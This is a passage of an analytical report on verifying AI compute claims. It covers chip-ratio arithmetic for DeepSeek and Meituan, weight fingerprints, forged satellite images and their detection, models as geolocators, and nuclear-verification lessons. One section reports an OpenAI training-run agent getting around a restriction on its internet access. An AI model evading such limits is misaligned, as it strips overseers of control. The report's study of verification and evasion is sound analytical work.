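A leaked transcript supports that reading. In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours answering investors' questions in private, and a record of the session circulated online. According to the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. The transcript is probably genuine, since Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused a funding round and that the leak frustrated Liang.

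Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, where memory matters most. For training, he estimates that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends. He concludes that 16,000 Ascends could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, which consists largely of generating and scoring answers. He also concludes that nothing establishes that they were used in pre-training.

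The arithmetic doesn't rule out training on Huawei chips, however. If one GB300 does the training work of eight to ten Ascends, 16,000 Ascends would equal 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s and could have done the work that DePue estimates for V4-Pro in roughly two and a half to four months. This assumes that DeepSeek had all the Huawei chips before the run, which a remark made in July doesn't show. Because the arithmetic fits both suppliers, the fingerprint is better evidence of which one DeepSeek used. DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4 on Blackwells and used Huawei chips to serve it and perhaps for part of the post-training.

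### LongCat-2.0 and the missing trace

Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made AI chips and no Nvidia chips. If the claim is true, it would be strong evidence that Chinese developers can do without American hardware. DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in the published weights.

Cunningham tested the claim by estimating how much computation the training took. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for an average token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as training DeepSeek-V3.

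Cunningham next had to identify the chip, which Meituan hadn't named. Meituan had disclosed that memory was the main bottleneck and that its chips had less of it than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. This rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C, with 128 gigabytes, and the 950 series, with 112 to 144. The older 910B has 64 gigabytes, so he assumed Meituan used that chip or something similar. He also assumed that the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak while working, and allowed for time lost to failures, restarts and communication delays. His estimate was about 1.7 million chip-days, or a little over a month on 50,000 chips.

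On average, each chip would have done about 6.8 × 10¹³ useful operations per second, a fifth of what an H800 managed in DeepSeek's V3 run. That is low enough to be plausible for an older chip in a cluster of this size. Cunningham concludes that Meituan's account is feasible and internally consistent. He adds that Meituan doesn't disclose how long the run took, how fully it used the chips or how often they failed, and that outsiders can't verify its claim that the run finished without going back to an earlier saved copy.

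The same arithmetic also fits Nvidia chips. At the speed of the V3 run, about 5,700 H800s could have trained LongCat-2.0 in 60 days. The evidence for Chinese chips is therefore mainly the technical detail that Meituan published. Meituan describes groups of up to 48 machines with fast links inside each group, and six ways of dividing the work among the chips. Cunningham thinks the model's design suits weak hardware, and most of his examples support this. The model's 135-billion-parameter block for storing common token patterns fits less well, because it saves calculation by using more memory, which Meituan says was its scarcest resource. But Meituan devised a special method for spreading the block across the cluster, so the choice doesn't contradict Cunningham's view.

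Meituan's account is detailed, which makes it harder to invent than a press release and lets other engineers look for errors. But Meituan gains if people believe it.

The missing fingerprint is weaker evidence for Meituan's claim than it seems. Suppose a checker gives the claim a 50 percent chance of being true, and DePue's method finds a trace in 70 percent of models initialized on Nvidia chips. If there is no trace, the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 77 percent. If Meituan had a reason to erase the trace and the chance of finding one was only 20 percent, the probability rises to just 56 percent. A clear Nvidia fingerprint, by contrast, would have disproved the claim that Meituan used only Chinese chips, at least for the initialization.

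A match with a Chinese chip would be much better evidence than the lack of a match with an Nvidia chip. Someone with access to a 910B could study how Huawei's version of the software lays out starting values and then search LongCat-2.0 for that layout. This would work only if the layout is distinctive and some of the starting values survived training.

The claim also applies only to LongCat-2.0, because a company can train one model on Chinese chips and another on Nvidia's. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) may have done this. Hugging Face found it to be the only notable developer whose training documents record the use of Huawei Ascends, but the newest Zhipu model that DePue could read fits Nvidia's Hopper chips.

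### Connecting the run to a building

Even a well-supported estimate of a training run rarely leads to a site, because the run may need very little power. DePue's best estimate for V4-Pro goes up to 2,500 Blackwells. At 1.2 kilowatts each, and with Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.74, those chips would need 5.2 megawatts of IT power. The top of his full range, 6,000 chips, would need 12.5 megawatts. With the same overhead, DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 H800s, at 700 watts each, needed about 2.5 megawatts.

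All of these are far below the 50 to 100 megawatts at which a site is easy to recognize from above. The run would be no easier to spot on a large campus. At Huawei's 170-megawatt Horinger campus, an extra 5 megawatts would be 3 percent of the total, which is smaller than the error in the estimate.

LongCat-2.0 is a better candidate for a satellite search. If a 910B draws about 400 watts, 50,000 of them would need roughly 35 megawatts of IT power. Cooling and other overheads would bring the total to about 49 megawatts, using Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4. A dedicated building of that size would be just about recognizable. To test Meituan's claim this way, a checker would first need to know where the cluster is supposed to be.

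When a claim includes a location, dates are more useful than capacity for checking it. On 23 February 2026, the American official said DeepSeek had already trained the new model. If pre-training took two to three months, it began no later than the end of December 2025. A checker with a candidate site in Inner Mongolia should look for images from that winter. If the building had no cooling or power supply in January, DeepSeek can't have trained V4 there.

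### OpenAI's announced pause

Sometimes a developer claims that it has stopped training. In late September 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

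A satellite could hardly confirm such a pause. The pause applied only to certain models and kinds of work, and ChatGPT continued to serve its users. A company that stops one run has good reason to use the chips for something else, such as answering questions or training a smaller model, and the data halls would then stay about as warm as before.

Even if OpenAI had left the chips idle, the change might be invisible. Suppose the paused work had used a tenth of the 840 megawatts of IT power at its Stargate campus in Abilene. The cooling system would have had 84 megawatts less heat to remove, so its fans could have run more slowly, which an image doesn't show. A cool week in Texas would have a similar effect. A whole building going cold for several nights would be notable, but a power failure or an equipment upgrade could explain it equally well.

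DePue's method doesn't help either, because it needs published weights and OpenAI keeps those of its leading models private. Internal records would be more informative. The scheduling software logs which job each chip ran, and the electricity meters may show power use rising and falling in a regular pattern, because thousands of chips training one model tend to calculate and exchange data in step.

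An inspector could also test whether the chips had done the work recorded in the logs. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* describes running models on dozens of combinations of hardware and software. Nearly all of these setups gave exactly the same results each time, with small, consistent differences between setups. If OpenAI claimed that it had used a group of chips to answer users during the pause, an inspector could regenerate a sample of the logged answers on the same setup and check whether they matched. OpenAI would have to provide the logs and access to the model, and the inspector would need some way to know that no chips were missing from the logs.

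## Forged, staged and concealed evidence

A genuine satellite image can mislead a checker by accident, for example when a map service joins pictures from different days. People with a stake in a claim can also mislead a checker on purpose. They can do this in four main ways, each of which gets past a different check.

| Deception | Example at a data center | Check it gets past | Test that exposes it |
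|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or generated file | Someone adds cooling units to a picture of a roof | Reading the image | Another provider's image of the same place and date |
| Genuine file with a false place or date | A company presents another firm's hall as its own | Examining the file for edits | Geolocation, dating, a search for earlier copies |
| Staged scene | An owner makes an idle hall look busy before a visit | A second satellite image | A different kind of sensor, or a visit the owner doesn't expect |
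| Concealment | An owner puts chips in a building that looks like a warehouse | A search of images | Records of chips and power, or a witness |

Forensic software won't detect a false caption on a genuine picture, because nobody has changed the pixels. An image from a second satellite would show the same staged scene, because the scene is really there. A checker therefore has to decide which deception is plausible before choosing a test.

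### Fake images from two wars

The best-documented recent forgeries of satellite images come from wars, not from disputes over data centers. In March 2026, the Tehran Times, a state-linked Iranian newspaper, posted two images on X that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reports that the post got more than 950,000 views.

The "before" image actually shows a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain. It matches a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025, down to the position of every vehicle. Buildings have different shapes in the "after" image. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* adds that the "after" image contains buildings missing from the "before" image, and that Google's detection tool found a SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to images they generate.

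According to DW, Iran did attack the base in Bahrain, and genuine images from Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage there. AAP notes that Al Jazeera had also reported two missile strikes on the American base in Qatar. The forged picture was worthless as evidence, but a reader who concluded from the forgery that neither base had been hit would have been wrong.

In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, pro-Pakistan accounts shared an image of India's Adampur air base with two craters, supposedly from the destruction of an air-defense battery. It got more than a million views on X, according to a repost of a report by France 24 (2025). According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, a comparison with current images showed that the craters were black spots somebody had added.

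A month later, another image of the same base, this one unaltered, circulated as proof that Pakistan had damaged a fighter jet there. The Week (2025) reports that the imagery analyst Damien Symon dated it to March, before the fighting, and identified a different type of jet undergoing maintenance. The dark soot nearby was routine. NDTV also relied on Symon, so the two Indian reports count as one check, though anyone with access to dated images of the base could repeat it.

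Forgers also impersonate image providers. DW describes an account on X that posted a picture of burning oil facilities in Qatar under the stolen logo of MizarVision, a company in Shanghai. The smoke plumes were nearly identical and had been pasted over a real image of the tanks. MizarVision said it had no accounts on X. A provider's logo on an image therefore doesn't show where the image came from.

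These forgeries started from real pictures, so a checker can search older images for the original. Vehicles are of little use for geolocation because they move, but they can help show that two pictures share an original. If every car is in the same place in pictures supposedly taken months apart, the pictures almost certainly come from the same original.

### How well detectors work

Software can also look for statistical traces of generation or editing. In *GDD* (2026), Arndt, Dias and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States tested such software on overhead images. They built a set of 18,410 real, generated and edited pictures, trained five detectors on part of it and tested them on the rest.

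When the test images came from the same sources and generators as the training images, four of the five detectors were right 94 to 99 percent of the time, and the fifth was right 65 percent of the time. The four better detectors caught only 72 to 83 percent of fakes from unfamiliar generators. When the real images also came from unfamiliar sources, their overall accuracy fell to between 69 and 82 percent.

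High scores on older collections are even less reliable. One detector that the team trained on a collection called FSI scored 100 percent on FSI and 48 percent on the new set, slightly worse than chance. Part of the problem, according to Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, is that many fakes in the older collections are blurred or warped, or even contain website logos. A detector can learn to spot these flaws and then miss a better forgery. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) trained its detectors on about 134,000 images from FSI and another older collection, DM-AER, so its results are weak evidence of how those detectors would do on a new forgery.

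How reliable a detector's result is also depends on how common fakes are. One of the Oak Ridge detectors recognized 93 percent of real images from unfamiliar sources, misclassifying the other 7 percent as fake, and caught 72 percent of fakes from unfamiliar generators. If half of all images were fake, a flagged image would have a 91 percent chance of being fake (0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.07)). If only one in a hundred were fake, the chance would be about 9 percent.

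These figures are for images that a model generated completely. The wartime forgeries were mostly edits of real pictures, so checking them means finding the part that was changed. The Oak Ridge team tested this separately, scoring from 0 to 1 how well the area marked by the software matched the edited area. A program trained on an older collection scored 0.95 on that collection and 0.27 on the new one. After training on the new one, it reached 0.80. Objects copied from elsewhere in the same picture were among the hardest edits to find. This is a serious weakness for checking data centers, because adding a few copied cooling units to an image could raise an estimate of a site's power.

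A SynthID watermark is more reliable evidence than a detector's score. But a missing watermark doesn't prove that an image is authentic, because other companies' tools don't add it. Nor does the watermark necessarily mean that the whole scene is invented, since AAP quotes the tool's finding as "all or part" of the image came from Google's AI.

### AI models as geolocators

Many people now ask a general AI model where a picture was taken. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested how accurately models can do this on 6,000 Flickr photographs, without giving them image search or other tools. The company's best model, Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 kilometers and placed 23.7 percent of the photographs within one kilometer. The median error was 181 kilometers for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 385 kilometers for Moonshot's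 Kimi K3.

The developer ran this test itself. The result is impressive, since Anthropic cites a median error of 151 kilometers for top players of the geography game GeoGuessr on a similar but not identical task. But half of the best model's answers were off by more than 37 kilometers, and a circle with that radius covers about 4,300 square kilometers, more than twice the area of Madison County. A checker can use such an answer to choose where to search, but not to identify a building.

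A famous name can lead models to the wrong location. In one of Anthropic's examples, two models connected a photograph of a pub in Cape Town with a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. One answered Wellington and the other, after some confusion, answered Melbourne.

Checking whether a photograph was taken at a claimed place is a different task, and models do it badly. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested five models on street photographs from 30 cities, asking whether each was taken within 150 meters of a named place. The models accepted 69.9 percent of the true claims and 37.7 percent of the false ones. If a claim is as likely to be true as false, a model's "yes" raises the probability that it is true only from 50 to 65 percent. No model reliably rejected false places 150 to 300 meters from the true one, about the distance between neighboring data halls.

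The models' stated confidence was little help, since it was at least 0.8 in 83.8 percent of the cases where they accepted a false claim. The exception was Opus 5, which rarely accepted a false claim with high confidence but also rejected more than half of the true claims.

Telling a model the supposed location makes the problem worse. In another test, Zhang and Wang told the models that the user had taken the picture near a landmark, which was true but imprecise. Where the pictures contained few clues, the models' typical error was about as large as the distance to the landmark, so they were in effect repeating the hint. Warning them that the hint might be wrong improved their accuracy by about four percentage points where the pictures were informative, and had no measurable effect elsewhere. A checker should therefore ask the model where a picture was taken without naming the claimed place.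 The results may not carry over to Inner Mongolia, because the source of the photographs has poor coverage of mainland China.

A model's explanation also needs checking. James Hays, a geolocation researcher at Georgia Tech, says that experts who audited models' reasoning found many details that looked suspicious or invented, often alongside a correct answer. Columbia Journalism Review describes an experiment in which one mistake led to the next. Grok, xAI's model, inferred that a flood picture came from Europe and then placed it in Venice, but it was from Spain. The models tested were also worse at dating pictures than at locating them.

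Testing a claimed time and place against physics works better. Zhang and Wang cite a 2018 study in which software calculated the sun's position from a single shadow and compared it with the position implied by the claimed time and coordinates. The software flagged 91.5 percent of the falsified photographs. Another person can also repeat a shadow calculation, unlike a model's impression of a street.

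### The same place and date from another source

The strongest practical test of a satellite image is to compare it with one of the same place on the same date from an independent provider or a different kind of sensor, because a forger can't change what other satellites recorded. According to the reposted France 24 report, the broadcaster's fact-checkers used a Sentinel-2 image taken the same day to refute a claim of damage at an air base in Jammu.

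Forgers usually start from a real picture, so most of a forgery will match a second image of the same subject. The checker has to compare the disputed feature itself, using a second image sharp enough to show it.

If there is no image from the same day, one from shortly before and one from shortly after can be nearly as good. Suppose a picture dated 1 June shows 40 chillers beside a hall, but another provider's images from 20 May and 10 June show none. It is far more likely that the picture or its date is false than that builders installed and removed 40 chillers within three weeks.

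The checker can also ask the supposed provider whether it took the picture and look for the image in its catalog. This would have exposed the false MizarVision account quickly. But the test depends on access to images. DW points out that fabricated pictures of the Iran war filled a gap that image providers had created by limiting access to real ones.

### What a signature on a file proves

A camera maker, news agency or satellite company can attach a signed provenance record to a picture. Software reduces the file to a short string of digits, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The company signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

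A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but not that the caption is true. If Google had signed the original image of the base in Bahrain, the signature would still have been valid when the Tehran Times said the base was in Qatar. It would also be valid on a picture of a staged scene, or on one that somebody altered before signing it.

A signed record is more useful if it includes the coordinates and time of capture. The checker can compare these with the caption, and then has to trust only the signer and the security of the signer's key. A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery, because many genuine pictures never had one and others lose it when someone takes a screenshot.

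### Staged scenes

An owner who wants a site to look busy can bring in cars, run fans or put a rack of impressive chips in the room that visitors see. Cameras will record the staged scene accurately, so it is useful to estimate how much it would cost to maintain.

Faking a data center's heat costs much more than parking cars outside it, which costs almost nothing. To make an empty hall look like one with 100 megawatts of working computers, the owner would need heaters that draw 100 megawatts, which would use 72,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost $3.6 million a month. A company trying to impress investors with a project worth billions could afford that, so thermal images of a warm building don't rule out staging. But they lower the chance of it much more than a full parking lot does.

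People can also use real equipment to deceive an inspector, as in the reported scheme of dismantling data centers after an inspection. Images of such a visit would have shown nothing suspicious.

Claims of staging can be false too. In March 2026, a picture spread online that supposedly showed an American strike on fighter jets that Iran had painted on the ground as decoys. Islam, in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, a fact-check for the Bangladeshi group Dismislab, found that someone had made the picture with Google's AI tools. The coordinates printed on it were gibberish, according to an AFP report in Taipei Times (2026). Someone who says that a data center is a sham should have to show evidence, as should an owner who says that it is real.

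### The cost of hiding a data center

Concealing a data center means hiding much more than the chips. If construction takes even a year, Sentinel-2 satellites pass over the site about 73 times. Once the computers are running, they need a power supply and give off heat day and night. The operator also has to hide the chip purchases and keep staff from revealing where they work.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared images as particularly promising because the heat of AI chips is difficult to mask. It also describes ways to evade each detection method, and recommends combining methods so that one covers the gaps in another. If ordinary images, thermal images, grid records and shipping records each had an independent 40 percent chance of revealing a hidden site, the probability that all four would miss it would be 0.6⁴,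 or about 13 percent.

In practice, the chances that different sources will reveal hidden chips are linked. An owner who puts the chips in a building that already uses a lot of electricity makes images, heat readings and grid records all less informative. Shipping records would be unaffected, so they add more to a search than another kind of image would.

Whether a state can hide a cluster depends mostly on its size. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that 100,000 H100s in one place would probably be detectable, but that a state could probably hide 5,000. Running 5,000 would take about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide already had more than ten megawatts of capacity, so 5,000 H100s could go into an existing building.

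A state could also divide a large cluster among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to be able to train one model across such sites, at a cost a determined government would accept. For these reasons, they recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding secret data centers.

The Blackwells in DePue's best estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need less power than 5,000 H100s, so by their estimate a state could hide them. A company without a government's help would find this harder, but might not need to try, because such a small site is hard to recognize anyway. If a search fails, saying that the site is hidden adds no evidence for the accusation.

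### Planted documents and selected pictures

Documents are easier to fake than buildings. Someone could publish a false tender or job ad, or leak a false purchase order, knowing that analysts look for them. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case involving an AI data center, but the risk is real because a document can influence how an analyst interprets other evidence. An analyst who has just read that a hall holds Huawei chips is likely to interpret an ambiguous picture of it as support for that claim.

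The best protection is a detail that a second party can confirm from its own records, such as the serial numbers in the bank filing on the Shanghai rack. A leaked order with no serial numbers, named supplier or delivery date contains nothing that others can confirm, so a checker should treat it only as a lead.

A job ad that a web archive saved a year before the dispute is less likely to have been planted than one that appeared the week after. A document is also more credible if it predicts something its author couldn't easily arrange, such as a new substation on a particular plot.

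An owner can mislead with genuine pictures by choosing which ones to release. In early March 2026, an authentic, correctly dated picture of only the working Building 1 at Huawei's Horinger campus would have been misleading about the campus, because Building 4 was still unfinished. The checker can ask for the whole frame, or choose the place and date and get an image without the owner's help.

### Missing and misleading traces in weights

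A developer who knows about DePue's test could also remove the initialization fingerprint from published weights or, in principle, leave a misleading one, as DePue's experiment with an AMD chip suggests.

How much this affects confidence in a reading depends on when the developer trained the model and what it would want people to believe. The readings for the six models that fit Blackwell remain strong because those models were already trained when DePue published his method in November 2026, and their developers had no obvious reason to fake evidence of chips that the United States bars from sale to China.

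A Hopper trace is weaker evidence that a developer didn't use Blackwells if the model was made after the test became public. Suppose a developer is equally likely to have used Blackwells or the older Hopper chips, and that before the test was public, 80 percent of Hopper runs and 10 percent of Blackwell runs would have left a Hopper trace. Some Blackwell runs would leave one because some models inherit old weights. A Hopper trace would then have left an 11 percent chance that the developer used Blackwells (0.1 ÷ 0.9). If developers' countermeasures raise the 10 percent to 40, that chance rises to 33 percent (0.4 ÷ 1.2). The percentages are invented, but such countermeasures would weaken the evidence whatever the exact figures. DePue's method will therefore be less useful for clearing a developer than for catching one, and a missing trace, as in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, should barely change a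 checker's estimate.

### True evidence dismissed as fake

The more people hear about forgeries, the easier it becomes to dismiss a genuine picture. PolitiFact warns about false accusations that real images are AI-made, and DW cautions that detectors produce false positives. In the Oak Ridge tests, one detector wrongly flagged 46 percent of genuine overhead images from unfamiliar sources, compared with 10 percent of those from familiar ones.

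Arndt and colleagues explain that real overhead images vary a lot with the sensor and the processing. This means a forgery detector may well misjudge a picture from a new satellite, which could be the best available evidence about a site. People can also mistake innocent errors, such as the seam in a mosaic or the false colors of a turning fan, for tampering.

A site's owner can falsely call a genuine picture AI-generated, which takes little effort and may delay a story for days. A checker should ask for the same quality of evidence from someone who calls a picture fake as from someone who relies on it. Good evidence of a fake would be the original picture that somebody altered, a feature that couldn't exist, or another provider's image that contradicts it. If the only evidence is a detector's score or an odd-looking shadow, the picture is unverified, and the checker should keep looking for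 a second image.

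## What arms-control verification shows about open-source evidence

Checking whether DeepSeek has Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia is a lot like checking whether a state is secretly enriching uranium. In both cases, a satellite can photograph the building but not the disputed equipment inside. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades, and they use open-source evidence for only part of the answer.

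### How nuclear verification divides the work

Nuclear verification starts with declarations. Iran, for example, has a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Under it, Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran must report the nuclear material at each one, describe its design, and let inspectors in to check. Worldwide, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 such checks in 2024 at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

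States also use national technical means, which are their own satellites and other remote sensors, to check compliance with a treaty without entering the other state's territory. The IAEA has no satellites, so it buys commercial images, as any outsider can. States and organizations sometimes volunteer information to the agency too. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes this as a very small part of the agency's information, and says the agency validates it, compares it with other evidence and raises it with the state concerned.

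Quevenco (2016), in *Completing the picture*, lists four routine uses of satellite images at the IAEA: checking what states have declared, planning inspections, monitoring changes at known sites, and looking for undeclared activities. In 2026, the agency used commercial images to check Iran's report of a 27 March attack on its heavy water plant at Khondab, and by 29 March it had seen severe damage there. Planet was delaying its images of Iran by two weeks at the time, so the agency must have had another supplier or special access.

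Arms-control analysts can compare satellite images with a country's declaration of its sites. If an image shows an enrichment plant that isn't on Iran's list, Iran has to explain the omission. No treaty requires DeepSeek to list its data centers, so analysts have no declaration to compare with an image of a data hall in Ulanqab.

### The enrichment plant at Yongbyon

North Korea has not admitted IAEA inspectors since 2009, so the agency has had to monitor the country's main nuclear complex, Yongbyon, from outside. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* reports that the agency watched a building go up there that was similar in size and design to two known uranium enrichment plants. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium can be used in weapons.

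By April 2026, satellite images showed a finished building at Yongbyon, North Korea, with generators, fuel tanks, cooling units and support buildings. *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, still described it only as "widely believed" to be an enrichment plant. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, inferred from the outside of the facility that North Korea's enrichment capacity would increase significantly, but he said the increase in production was "not easy to calculate" without a visit (Euronews, 2026).

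The evidence about the inside of the building came from North Korea. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, visited an enrichment plant in June, and state media published photographs without saying where it was. The photographs showed cascades, which are groups of connected centrifuges, on two floors. The IAEA compared the photographs with satellite images and identified the plant as the new two-story building at Yongbyon, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026), a trade-press story on the agency's report of 28 August.

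The analysts' inference from outside the building was apparently right, but confirming it took pictures from inside. North Korea chose those pictures, and it wants to look strong. The agency's estimate of up to 28 cascades is also only for the building's capacity. Like the IT power of a data hall, it doesn't show how much equipment is installed or working.

### The tunnels at Isfahan

Iran stored some of its most highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Commercial images later showed vehicles regularly coming and going around the tunnel entrance.

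On 6 February 2026, the agency told Iran what it had seen and asked to check the tunnels' design and the material stored there. Iran replied the same day that the complex had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" and repeated its earlier position that conditions made normal inspections impracticable. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. By early June, the agency had visited only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

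The vehicles could have been moving uranium, repairing the entrance or blocking it. The agency faced the same uncertainty at the Natanz and Fordow sites. PBS reports that the agency said it could not confirm "the nature and the purpose of the activities" there without access. The images gave inspectors a good reason to visit Isfahan but were not a substitute for a visit.

The agency's last knowledge of the uranium itself dates from June 2025, when it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of that. A year later, the agency could not say how much was left or where it was. It did not even know the precise location of one declared enrichment plant, because the attacks had begun before it could make a planned check there.

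### Why construction is easier to establish than purpose

A building takes months to put up, stays in one place and looks much the same to every satellite. But its roof hides the equipment that determines its use, and the same exterior can fit several uses. The plant at Yongbyon has generators and cooling units, two of the three features Epoch AI uses to recognize a data center. If the same building had been in an industrial park in Inner Mongolia, an analyst might reasonably have listed it as a possible data center. At Yongbyon, its location in a nuclear complex and its resemblance to two known plants made enrichment much more likely.

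Nuclear test sites present the same difficulty. Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* summarizes studies from July 2023 to March 2024 of four sites, in North Korea, the United States, Russia and China. Wasil and colleagues cite the group's finding of new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, the Chinese site. The tunneling and drilling don't show whether China plans a nuclear explosion, smaller experiments that the test ban would allow, or only maintenance.

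Some nuclear equipment is recognizable in satellite images, but AI chips are harder to identify in transit because they travel in ordinary crates. *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs* (Lafitte, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains that images sharper than half a meter allow IAEA analysts to tell the casks and cylinders used for nuclear material from ordinary containers.

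Nuclear material can also leave a trace after somebody removes it. In 2019, the IAEA gave Iran the detailed information behind the agency's questions about possible undeclared material there (IAEA, 2025). In 2019 and 2020, inspectors visited three of the four undeclared locations in question. They found man-made uranium particles at all three, the IAEA's director general later told its governing board. The particles were physical evidence that uranium had been there, whatever Iran had used it for.

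Chips leave no comparable residue. An inspector who reached a data hall a month after its Blackwell chips were removed might find suitable racks and cooling pipes, but these wouldn't prove which chips had been there. The closest equivalent is the initialization fingerprint in published weights, which identifies the hardware behind a model but not the building that housed it.

### Where AI hardware differs

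Chips, like enriched uranium, are small and easy to move. Both the Isfahan tunnels and the Megaspeed case involve goods that inspectors had once seen and that someone could have moved afterwards. A chip is therefore better compared to a cylinder of uranium, which inspectors have to count and track, than to a reactor, which they can watch from space.

Data centers are much more common than nuclear facilities, and most of their work is unrelated to AI. Iran has 22 declared nuclear facilities, while China has hundreds of large data centers. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that data centers used more than 80 percent of their electricity for work other than AI. A treaty that required inspectors to visit every large data center would send them mostly to sites with nothing relevant to inspect, including some that run governments' secret networks.

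Training and serving also look alike from outside, because both use the same chips and turn electricity into heat. Even a power meter inside the building could be misleading. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, chips run at 40 percent of their peak during training and 20 percent while serving users. An operator could slow the training to 20 percent to make it look like serving. The run would take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which a determined government might accept.

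An operator can switch a cluster from serving models to training them within a day by loading different software. An enrichment plant can also switch to a more highly enriched product, but inspectors with access can sample it. To check a cluster's past work, inspectors would need records that the operator couldn't falsify.

Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the amount of hardware needed for a given level of AI ability also falls quickly over time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of about three each year, and that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If both trends continued, the power needed would fall by a factor of about 4.8 a year. A training run that requires a 100-megawatt site today would need about 4 megawatts two years later, and a satellite search would probably miss a site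 that small.

This matters less if a treaty limits only the most capable models at any given time, because the developers with the most chips would probably still build those, and they would still need very large sites.

### What proposals for AI agreements expect from images

Wasil and colleagues examine ten ways to verify an AI agreement. They use "national technical means" more broadly than arms-control treaties do, to cover any method a state can use with little or no help from the suspected country, including satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three other methods are inspections of data centers, chip factories and developers, which need the country's permission. The last two are kinds of reporting built into the chips. The researchers conclude that images can reveal large sites but not violations that happen only in software.

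One proposal is for states to promise not to interfere with each other's remote sensing, as the parties to the START nuclear treaties did. Without such a promise, a state could put a data center underground, release its heat into a large body of water or hide its electricity use inside a power plant.

Satellite radar can detect signs of digging. A satellite takes two radar images from almost the same position at different times, and software compares the returning waves. According to Lafitte and colleagues, this can reveal ground that has risen or sunk by centimeters, or by a few millimeters in ideal conditions. A series of measurements could therefore show that an underground hall was being excavated, but it would not show what the hall was for.

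Scher and Thiergart rely mainly on access to declared data centers, where inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between chips to stop operators from secretly switching to training. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links with each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough to send text to users but not to exchange the data that a large training run requires. Inspectors could check cables and network equipment without reading any of the operator's code.

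Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification:

1. security features inside the chips
2. devices that intercept data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure things such as power use
4. whistleblower programs
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Satellite images and open sources are only "less robust" supplements to these. They would be most useful for one of the paper's four goals, making sure that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

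In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect satellite images and intelligence to show a state the "broad shape" of another state's investments in computing and power, but little about what the computers are doing. They think that nobody could verify rules on data-center computations today, but that states could after five years of serious effort.

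| Proposal | Role of images and open sources | What would do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | A starting point for finding large undeclared sites | A combination of methods, with inspections where states allow them |
| Scher and Thiergart | A way to monitor data centers, less reliable than tracking chips | Chip counts, cameras and control of the supply chain |
| Baker and colleagues | A supplement | Six layers on chips, around chips and among staff |
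| Harack and colleagues | A broad view of infrastructure | Verification hardware inside data centers |

All four proposals give images a limited role. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups overlap. Scher contributed to the Oxford report, Miles Brundage is an author of both that report and the six-layer paper, and Wasil and colleagues thank Baker for several ideas. Lennart Heim, who argued in 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, is another author of the six-layer paper. But people outside these groups encountered the same limit in the nuclear cases.

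### Searching for sites or tracking chips

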